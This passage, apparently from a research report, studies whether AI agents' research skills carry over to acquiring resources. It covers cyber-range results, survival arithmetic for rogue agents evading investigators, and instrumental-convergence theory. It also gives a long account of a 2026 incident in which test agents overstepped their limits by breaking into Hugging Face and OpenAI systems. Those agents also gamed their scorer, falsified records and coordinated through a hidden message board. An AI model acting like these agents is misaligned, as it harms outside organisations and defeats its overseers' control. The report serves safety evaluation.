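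If that is right, the four skills in the case for transfer may be less general than they sound. Noticing failure is easy when a program prints an error message, but much harder when a potential customer doesn't reply. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested repaired their code without help but kept to a failing research plan. In November 2025, METR observed something similar in earlier agents, which could solve many hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party.

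Budgeting $100 well is poor evidence that an agent could turn $10,000 into more income. To keep growing, it would have to do this with larger and larger sums. The Decoder reports that in METR's earlier tests, agents often solved small, cheap tasks faster than people did but fell behind as budgets grew and tasks got harder.

However, METR compared agents' performance on different kinds of task at a single point in time, and agents that were weaker at some tasks weren't necessarily incapable of them. On METR's task of designing new AI tests, models came much closer to the required standard over the following months. Companies also have a strong incentive to train agents that can make and revise high-level plans. 80,000 Hours considers it uncertain whether more of the current training will be enough to achieve this or new methods will be needed. The evidence against transfer is strong for the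 models of early 2026, but it doesn't show a permanent limit.

### Network attack as a test

Network attacks can help distinguish between these explanations because they face opposition but give clear feedback. Somebody has set up defences to keep the intruder out, but a login either works or fails. Agents should do badly at network attacks if the obstacle is opposition, and well if it is a lack of feedback.

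AISI tests this on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring it to taking it over completely. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

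GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts according to the first results, reported by The Decoder, and in three of ten according to AISI's later account. By then AISI had also received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts. This newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It succeeded in three of ten attempts there, while the older version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

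Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly increase how often an agent finishes a long task. If a task had 32 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, an agent that passed each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its runs. At 98.4%, it would finish 60%. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation helps explain why a newer version of the same model could do so much better.

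These ranges were easy in important ways. The agents started with network access, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access.

A harder range, Zero Energy, followed in December 2026. AISI spent five months building it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI had not planted any route for an attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

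Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's results imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% on this simulation. Sol's failures show that the simulation wasn't trivially easy and that the ability to solve it appeared within a few months.

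How the agents worked is the best evidence so far that research skill helps agents get past defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the agents forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining findings from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had given them only the objective. Working this way is much closer to doing a research project than to following a list of known attacks. AISI had not seen models do original, experimental security research before, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

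The result has several limits. A configuration error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. The models ran without their usual safeguards, one common Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network had automated protection but no security staff, and it was smaller and tidier than most real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who cautioned that the tests provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. However, AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do, and thinks larger budgets or better scaffolding could improve them.

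The results show that a model can use research methods in a setting where someone has tried to make it fail. They do not prove that training on research caused the improvement, because OpenAI may have trained the Astra models directly on security tasks.

### Clear feedback and free retries

So opposition alone doesn't seem to explain why current agents fail. They may also do well in artificial settings and badly in real ones, regardless of the feedback.

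The security company Irregular has tested this to some extent by giving models tasks that involve attacking real software and hardware, each with a concrete objective. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were between 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite." *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which combines real web vulnerabilities with simulated company networks, likewise found that leading systems completed "a non-trivial fraction" of its attack tasks. Agents can still make progress against real targets, though these are clearly harder than AISI's ranges.

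Agents did well against fixed defences when feedback was clear, but they did badly when feedback was poor, even with no opponent. When METR had agents design AI tests, nobody opposed them and a bad design did no damage, yet METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The agents could not run a program to learn whether an expert would value their work. Real customers in the business trials were equally hard to read.

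The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ in many ways, and the realism of a task still affects how well agents do. METR has found that agents do worse on messier software tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it. Feedback may explain part of this, because real work usually has vaguer standards and slower results than a test.

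Clear feedback is only half of what the ranges provided. The agents could also fail as often as they liked. A failed login taught the agent something, but no defender learned from it and blocked the next attempt. METR's phrase "difficult or risky" covers both conditions, and they can come apart when an agent tries to acquire resources:

- **Renting a server** gives quick feedback and usually allows another try. An error message tells the agent what went wrong.
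- **Applying for a bank account** gives a clear answer, but a rejected application may make the bank suspicious of the next one.
- **Bidding for freelance work** is cheap to repeat, but a client who doesn't answer gives no reason.
- **Building a reputation** offers slow feedback and few second chances, because bad reviews stay visible.

Research practice should help most with renting a server and least with building a reputation. For the same reason, a strong research agent should find it easier to steal computing power than to run an honest business, at least at first. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. If an intrusion at that price gave an agent a machine that rents for $480 a day, it would pay for itself in a little over eight hours. But the goal in Zero Energy was to gain control of the network, not to keep it, and once a real owner starts looking for the intruder, the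 agent can no longer retry without consequences.

### Errors that end the operation

A research agent can rerun a failed experiment. If it makes a mistake on one day in five, and each mistake wastes the whole day, it will need 225 days on average to finish 180 days of work, which is a tolerable delay. If each mistake instead ended the operation, the agent's chance of lasting 180 days would be 0.8¹⁸⁰, which is effectively zero.

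A completed six-month project therefore reveals little about how often an agent would make a fatal error somewhere less forgiving. If the daily chance of a fatal error is p, and it stays the same, the chance of lasting n days is:

P(survive n days) = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Daily chance of a fatal error | Lasts 30 days | Lasts 180 days | Lasts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 16% | 3% |
| 0.4% | 89% | 49% | 23% |
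| 0.1% | 97% | 84% | 69% |

An agent needs a daily risk of exposure below about 0.38% to have an even chance of lasting 180 days. If it takes 100 actions a day that could each expose it, even a 1% daily risk allows only one exposing error in every 10,000 actions.

Time horizons don't measure reliability anywhere near this level. On the curve used earlier for Mythos Preview, an agent completes tasks 99% of the time only if they are shorter than 1/99 of its 50% horizon. For a 40-hour horizon, that is about 24 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because an accurate estimate would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort it.

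Most mistakes outside the laboratory aren't fatal either. An agent can continue after a lost sale or a crashed program. The daily risk of a fatal mistake is the chance of making a mistake that day multiplied by the share of mistakes that are fatal. An agent that errs on 20% of days therefore has a 1% daily risk if one mistake in 20 is fatal, and a 0.1% risk if one in 200 is.

Research skill can reduce both numbers when the problem is technical. For example, METR estimated that an expert would need more than 20 hours to build a system that runs a language model and survives hardware failures. An agent that can build such a system would be interrupted only briefly by a breakdown that could otherwise shut it down permanently. But a second server doesn't help if the agent's only bank account is frozen, or if an investigator traces the payment for both servers to the same account.

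METR judged rogue replication by OpenAI's models very unlikely in the six months after November 2025, in large part because it expected an agent evading police or fraud investigators to need significant robustness and reliability in operations much more complex than those in its tests. Later models have much longer time horizons, but their scores still come mostly from tasks where mistakes have no consequences.

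The calculation assumes a constant risk, but the risk could fall or rise over time. An agent that survives its first weeks has probably found a safe provider and learned some local rules, which may lower its risk. But the longer it operates, the longer its trail of payments and messages becomes, and the more time investigators have to follow it.

### Whether copies make up for unreliability

One reply is that no single agent has to be reliable if there are many. With a 1% daily risk, an agent has only a 16% chance of lasting 180 days, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one agent lasts that long is 83% with ten agents and 97% with 20. Survivors can also replace those that disappear. Each agent would last 100 days on average, so by the growth condition given earlier, the average population grows if each agent funds a new copy more than once every 100 days.

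This is a serious reply, because success is easier to identify in acquiring resources than in research. A laboratory that starts ten projects and gets nine bad papers still has to work out which one is good, but no one has to work out which agents survived, since they are the ones still running.

But the benefit disappears if the failures aren't independent. Suppose each of ten agents has a daily risk of 0.1%, so that any one of them alone would have an 84% chance of lasting 180 days. If they share a payment account or a method of communication, exposing one agent may expose them all. If it does, the group's daily risk is about 1%, and the extra copies reduce the operation's chance of lasting 180 days from 84% to 17%.

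Agents that run on the same model may fail at the same tasks, even if they share nothing else. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies helps with the mixed tasks. If an identity check is one of the tasks the model always fails, a thousand copies will fail it too, although they might still find a company that doesn't require one.

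The reply also holds only if the copies already exist. An agent that starts alone needs to be most reliable at the beginning, when it has the least experience. This problem goes away if a person launches a hundred agents, or if the first agent can quickly steal more machines.

### Sorting the skills

Tests so far can't fully separate transfer from direct training, because companies train the same models on research, programming and security at once. The tests can show whether models that have a skill in technical projects also use it in settings closer to acquiring resources. In the table, "carries over" means only that models use the skill in both settings, and "not shown" means that good evidence is missing, so transfer may still be possible.

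| Skill | Does it carry over? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Installing, running and repairing software | Carries over | Claude Opus 4.6 left a working copy of a language model on an attacked server in 81% of the runs in which it didn't refuse |
| Forming and testing technical hypotheses | Carries over | Both Astra models did this on Zero Energy and solved the range in every completed run |
| Following a long technical plan towards a given goal | Carries over | Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in six of ten attempts |
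| Noticing failure and changing course | In part | Agents adapted on the cyber ranges, but the research agents in the shadow evaluations kept weak plans |
| Managing a budget | In part | Agents did well on small, cheap tasks but fell behind people as budgets grew |
| Earning money from work that a computer can check | In part | GPT-5's simulated thefts from smart contracts brought in 6% more than the model cost to run |
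| Deciding what is worth doing | Not shown | METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, although newer designs came close |
| Finding customers and keeping their trust | Not shown | The seven agents in the Bottleneck Labs trial earned nothing from customers |
| Staying hidden and predicting an opponent's response | Not shown | METR found agents significantly weaker here in early 2026, and AISI's ranges had no human defenders |
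| Avoiding fatal errors for months | Not shown | The tests were short, and most let agents fail without lasting consequences |

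## Do models take resources that nobody gave them?

Models have already taken resources that nobody gave them, on a large scale. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. They were trying to pass a cybersecurity test and were looking for something that would help. A 2008 theory predicts that AI systems will seek resources whatever their goals are. People disagree about whether the incident supports that theory or only shows agents going too far to finish a task.

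### Why almost any goal might call for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do this even without a desire for power, because more computing power would help it play better chess and it couldn't play at all if it were switched off.

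The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its best-known form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He lists subgoals that would help with a wide range of final goals, including self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged and acquiring resources. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that work in the economy. Its "resource constraint thesis" is that an agent needs money, energy and above all computing power whatever its goal, because an AI can't run without computing power. That is hard to deny, but it doesn't mean the agent has to find these resources itself. An agent that works for a company usually gets its computing power from the company.

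Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent in a world with a finite number of states, where a reward function gives each state a value. They defined the power of a state s as:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in state s now, and V*(s) is the most reward an agent starting from s can expect over time. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. A state therefore has high power if agents with many different goals could do well from there.

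Their main result is that, in worlds with certain symmetries, keeping more options open is optimal for most reward functions. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or keep running and choose among three others. Its reward depends only on the final state. If every ranking of the four states is equally likely, the best state is one of the three in 75% of cases. With n final states available to an agent that keeps running, the share is n/(n + 1), so with a hundred such states, staying on is optimal for about 99% of reward functions.

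The proof assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no current model does. It also counts reward functions without accounting for the fact that developers choose between them, however imperfectly. If training makes stopping at the end of a task the most rewarding outcome, an optimal agent stops, even if many other goals would have kept it running.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, preserving its own desires, and making choices that allow more choices later. He finds none towards the other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

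Gallow finds a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later, which is close to Turner's result, so much depends on whether taking a resource leaves an agent with more options. It often would, but an agent that steals a server may lose the options it started with when the owner notices. Both analyses also assume goals chosen at random, while a model's goals come from its training, so they can't predict how often a particular model will take something. Finding that out requires observing what models do.

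### When a task gives a reason to take more

An agent doesn't need a long-term goal to have a reason to take resources. Suppose it cares only about passing one task, and passes with probability p₀ using what it has. With an extra resource it would pass with probability p₁, but there is a chance r that trying to take the resource ruins the attempt. The agent gains by trying if:

(1 − r)p₁ > p₀

For an agent that cares only about passing, if the extra resource would raise the chance of passing from 90% to 95%, taking it is worthwhile only when the risk is below about 5%. If the task is impossible with what the agent has, p₀ is zero, so the agent has nothing to lose and even a small chance of success justifies almost any risk. An agent that also cares about staying within its permissions needs a larger gain.

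OpenAI's data fit this pattern. The July test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task.

Training can teach agents this behaviour. If the score doesn't depend on how an agent passed, reinforcement learning rewards cheating as much as honest work. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software package, but found an unknown weakness in the testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the systems around them. OpenAI thinks rewarding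 this behaviour may have made the model more likely to do similar things in its cybersecurity tests.

METR rates incidents by *overreach*, meaning how far an agent knowingly goes beyond what the user intended. Its examples include escaping from a test environment and using resources the agent wasn't supposed to have. Before July, METR had already found that agents routinely overreached or deceived people when tasks were hard, either to finish the task or to appear to have finished it.

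### The attack on Hugging Face

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use only that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The fullest account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning.

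On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

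Within hours, the agents found a way to cheat by calculating the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days on joint projects to fool this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have just submitted their answers.

Some agents tried to replace impossible programs with solvable ones, while others tried to tamper with their own records or the grading. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that could be traced to it.

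These projects lasted longer than the agents that worked on them. The coordinator had taken over from the agent that started the board, which had the same task but much less budget left. The older agent sent the coordinator a file of notes, and the coordinator skipped work that the notes listed as done. In another project, agents near the end of their runs set up experiments that would report on the scorer after they had submitted their answers, so they would never see the results. Other agents improved on each attempt, and on 11 July one experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

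The agents also collected resources along the way:

- **Computing power.** On 9 July they gained control of a sandbox that another organisation had rented from Modal, a cloud company. They shared it, used it to reach the internet more freely and later launched attacks from it.
- **Accounts.** On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for the others.
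- **Access.** On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform.

Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board at the time, and over 90% of them took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

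The attack lost most of its participants early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs. The eleven most important coordinators they identified were all gone by then. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some found that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and one decided to wait for the service to recover.

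The activity inside OpenAI continued despite this. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked the company's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests.

### What the agents were after

The agents' reasoning shows what they expected to gain. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak recruitment hour. An agent could have several motives.

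| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The classifier also labeled about 60% of the agents as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and they warn that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for the analysis, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own records. But the labels match what the agents spent their time on, and the test would still be the main motive if the percentages were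 off by ten or twenty points.

Even so, two-thirds of the agents also showed interest in infrastructure or credentials that the group could share. Credentials are a typical instrumental goal, and an agent may collect them before it has a specific use for them. One leading attacker had no clear plan for how Hugging Face would help with its task, but aimed to find something useful and share it. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to seek access and information that might help the group.

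The coordinator is a useful counterexample. It treated Hugging Face's systems as a possible route to the programs the agents had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to stop pursuing the access, as one would expect if it sought the access only to pass the test. But its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

Several agents weighed risks much as the formula above suggests. The agent that invented the experiments on the scorer withdrew from a more ambitious version when its turn came. It was already confident that its answer would pass, and it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might ruin its submission in more than 20%. Another agent had a large budget left but believed it had disqualified itself by seeing a flag it wasn't supposed to see. It agreed to end its run for the group because it thought its own prospects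 were probably near zero.

But self-interest doesn't explain why agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores. Some agents described this as altruistic. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which could explain the behaviour. Whatever the cause, an agent that will give up its own task for others is trying to do more than complete that task.

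Many of the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In late July, before the investigators published their findings, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have regarded their actions as cheating. It reported that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, thought the agent was mapping out what it could do and wasn't trying to break things. He may be right that the agents didn't want to cause damage.

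A few agents did hold back. One recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). The agent that proposed the email, however, was already using a hijacked machine. Pressure from other agents could also override an agent's restraint. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

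No agent reported the attack to a human. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered raising an alarm about this kind of behaviour, but none tried. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

### Other breaches and a case of mining

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs from its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Willison (2026), quoting Anthropic's figures, notes that the incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, and that the earliest incident was in April.

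Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But we can infer little from this rate about what Claude would do if it had the chance, because an agent in a properly isolated run can't reach a real company at all. The cause was also partly different from that of the July attack. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the tests were supposed to take place in isolated, fictional environments, and that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is fictional is mistaken about its situation. Its behavior after it finds evidence that the company is real is more informative. The three models involved, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal prototype, each behaved differently at that point.

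Researchers at Alibaba reported that during training, their agent ROME mined cryptocurrency on GPUs they had provided for other work. Its prompts didn't include instructions to mine, and its tasks didn't require it. Of all these cases, this one is the hardest to explain as an agent only trying to finish its task. Mining also turns computing power into money, which an agent would need to support itself. However, a model tries many different actions during reinforcement learning, so it may start mining without any plan for the proceeds. Alibaba also owned the GPUs and paid for the electricity.

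### Overeager work or a step towards power

In mid-2026, before the July incident became known, METR reported that it knew of no egregious attempt to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Whether that finding still holds depends on what counts as long-term power. The agents in the July incident took far more than they needed for any one task, and they kept their joint projects going as individual agents came and went. But nearly all of them were trying to pass a test that would soon be over.

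Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, thinks the agents' behaviour went more than half of the way from the simple cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover. She wasn't predicting when a takeover might happen. Earlier cases typically involved one agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and some took risks for the group. She thinks another change of the same size could lead agents to try to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She acknowledges that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide or to pursue a long-term plan.

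One commenter in the online discussion of Cotra's assessment suggested a simpler alternative, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so. The evidence about motives mostly supports this. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by humans, although agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks. If the agents had wanted to keep their access for long, they should have worried more about human investigators than about the scorer.

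How the agents behave after they succeed would separate the two views. An agent that wants only to pass should give up its stolen access once it has passed, while an agent that values access for its own sake, or for some later purpose, should try to keep it. The July incident offers little evidence either way, because each run ended when the agent submitted its answer, and no agent in the investigation learned its score. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh, in *Ajeya Cotra*, that some agents with solvable tasks had also joined the message board. That counts slightly against the simpler explanation, but most of the active agents had impossible tasks.

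Most of what happened is better explained by agents trying to complete their tasks. That is only partly reassuring, because an agent with a longer task has more time to use whatever it takes. An agent that reaches an impossible step in a six-month project could use a stolen credential for months, while one that will submit its answer tomorrow has little use for it. If developers keep rewarding agents for finishing long tasks without checking how they did it, the habit of taking whatever helps finish a task could lead agents to acquire and keep resources, even if none of them ever values power for itself.

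Whether models do this also depends heavily on circumstances. At most 6% of the agents found the board, assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000, but over 90% of those active there during the attack took part. Opportunity and the example of other agents therefore seem to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers. That is encouraging for normal use, but a stolen model or one in a company's internal tests could run without those instructions.

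### Taking resources came before long research projects

The agents that did this were far from able to complete a six-month project. A six-month project is about 88 times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon under METR's usual scoring rule, and 14 times as long if METR discards the attempts to cheat. OpenAI describes the internal model behind most of the attack as comparable to Sol in scale, though METR has published no horizon for it. An assessor who worried about stolen computing power only once models could complete such projects would be too late.

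A group of agents may also be able to do more than a single agent's horizon suggests. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. The group could run experiments that ruined the chances of the agent that tried them, because the other agents would learn from the result.

The group's agents made fast progress against Hugging Face's defences, where they could see at once whether a command had worked. They made much less progress on deceiving the scorer, because they couldn't see whether it would accept an answer, and their main assumption about it was wrong. They found no general way to deceive it during the week that the investigators studied. The tests of research and business showed the same contrast between clear and poor feedback.

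The incidents also show that an agent can take resources without supporting itself on them. OpenAI ran the agents on its own computers and paid for them, so the agents needed no income and had none. They were still at Level 1 on the ladder in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, because OpenAI could stop them by ending their runs. When most of the runs ended on 12 July, the attack shrank within hours. Neither Anthropic's breaches nor ROME's mining involved an agent that paid its own costs.

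The operation did persist in one way that the ladder doesn't describe. OpenAI had unknowingly wiped an earlier message board when it rebuilt the affected service on 6 July, and new agents created another within about two days. Citing OpenAI's technical report, Cotra told Dwarkesh that by 19 July, after the main attack, agents based on a different model had found the old messages and continued the work. They eventually replaced the programs they had to attack, which the earlier agents had failed to do. None of these agents had to survive or pay for a successor, because OpenAI kept launching new ones.

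## What evaluation would show whether research skill transfers?

Researchers could give an agent several versions of a task that differ in a single feature. They could also train a model on research alone and measure whether it gets better at acquiring resources. Either test would be more informative than scoring many models on research and resource acquisition to see whether the same models do well on both. They probably would, but this would be weak evidence of transfer, because newer models are better at nearly everything.

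### Why a correlation is weak evidence

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares how public benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, such as maths and coding. The correlations are partly due to the spread in the models' release dates. METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and Epoch AI points out that models so far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark.

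*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks, four of which represent paid work or multi-step tool use. A single factor accounted for about three-quarters of the variation that the benchmarks shared, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in that factor.

A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two abilities are related after removing the part that a third variable explains. If R is research skill, A is skill at acquiring resources, G is general capability and ρ is the correlation between two of them, then:

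ρ_RA·G = (ρ_RA − ρ_RG × ρ_AG) / √((1 − ρ_RG²)(1 − ρ_AG²))

A high correlation between research and resource acquisition can be weak evidence of transfer once general capability is controlled for. Suppose the two have a correlation of 0.90 with each other, and correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 with general capability. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.90 − (0.92 × 0.95) = 0.026 and the denominator is about 0.122, so the partial correlation is only about 0.21.

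Even this figure would be very uncertain. With 20 models, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.27 to 0.61, and it would take nearly 90 models to distinguish 0.21 from zero. Small errors in the original correlations would also change it substantially. If the first correlation were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the result would be 0.05, and at 0.92 it would be 0.38.

Controlling for general capability can also hide real transfer. If research practice makes a model better at planning in general, and better planning helps the model earn money, the partial correlation will exclude that benefit because it counts as general capability. A partial correlation near zero would therefore not prove that research training is irrelevant.

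Some evidence suggests that benchmarks measure more than one ability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component and a second of borderline significance, which it describes as being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. Zhu found that the four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor, but that several factors predicted a model's score on an economic benchmark slightly better than a single factor did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best. Research scores might likewise contain some information about resource acquisition beyond general capability, but a leaderboard can't show whether one skill causes the other.

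### Tasks that differ in one feature

The following design is this report's own proposal. It starts with a research task and changes one feature at a time until the task resembles resource acquisition.

For example, an agent might have to build and improve a program that forecasts electricity demand in a simulated region, a project that would take a skilled person about 40 hours. The basic version is a bounded task with checkable feedback. Each of the other versions differs from it in one row of the table.

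| Feature | Basic version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A score arrives seconds after each forecast | The same score arrives 30 simulated days later, with more forecasts due in the meantime |
| Opponent | The data come from a neutral source | A rival studies the agent's forecasts and alters the data to mislead it |
| Errors | The agent can withdraw a bad forecast and try again | One very bad forecast closes the project permanently |
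| Resources | The agent has enough computing power for the whole project | The agent has enough for two days and must sell forecasts to pay for more |

People would also find some of these changes difficult, so skilled people should attempt every version too. If delaying feedback lowers an agent's success rate from 70% to 30% and people's from 80% to 60%, the agent has lost 20 percentage points more than people have. This extra loss is the result that matters, because it shows a weakness of the agent and not just a harder task.

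The four answers to the question of transfer predict different patterns:

| Answer | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Long-task ability is general | Agents lose little more than people do in any version |
| It is specific to work with checkable feedback | Agents lose much more with delayed feedback, but little more against an opponent if feedback stays quick |
| Acquiring resources is easier and arrives first | Weaker models can cover their costs before they can finish the basic project |
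| The ability may exist without the inclination | None of these results, because every version tells the agent what to do |

If performance drops much further when errors are final, even with quick feedback, that would suggest that agents also depend on being able to retry without penalty. To test whether the ability to acquire resources emerges first, the evaluation needs one more version, in which the agent only has to pay its bills and can do so through routine work. Otherwise, poor forecasts alone could keep it from earning anything.

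Distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one takes about 97 runs of each version at conventional levels of statistical confidence, so the basic version and the four changed ones would need 485 runs. Testing all 16 combinations of the four features would need only about 208, because every run would count towards all four comparisons. It would also show whether some features, such as delayed feedback and final errors, matter mainly in combination. Both totals would be higher in practice because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and the test would need many tasks from different fields.

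Researchers have already run matched comparisons of this kind for other purposes. Zhang and Shang gave their simulated economies the same starting conditions, prompts and random seeds, then changed one element at a time. In four economies, they removed the rule that stopped an agent from acting when it ran out of energy. Agents in these economies transferred energy to each other once, compared with 41 times in the matched originals. Because the economies were matched, it is hard to attribute this drop to anything but the rule change. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) made a similar comparison of training environments and found that adding small amounts of irrelevant information to what an agent sees consistently improved how well its training carried over to other domains.

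The evaluators should decide before the first run which results would support each answer. Zhu did this and reported a failed prediction that missed its threshold by a tenth of a percentage point. Including people who expect different results would also help. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* acknowledges that the researchers who ran the shadow evaluations are known for a particular position on the subject, and says they want "adversarial collaborators" in future tests.

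### Training on research alone

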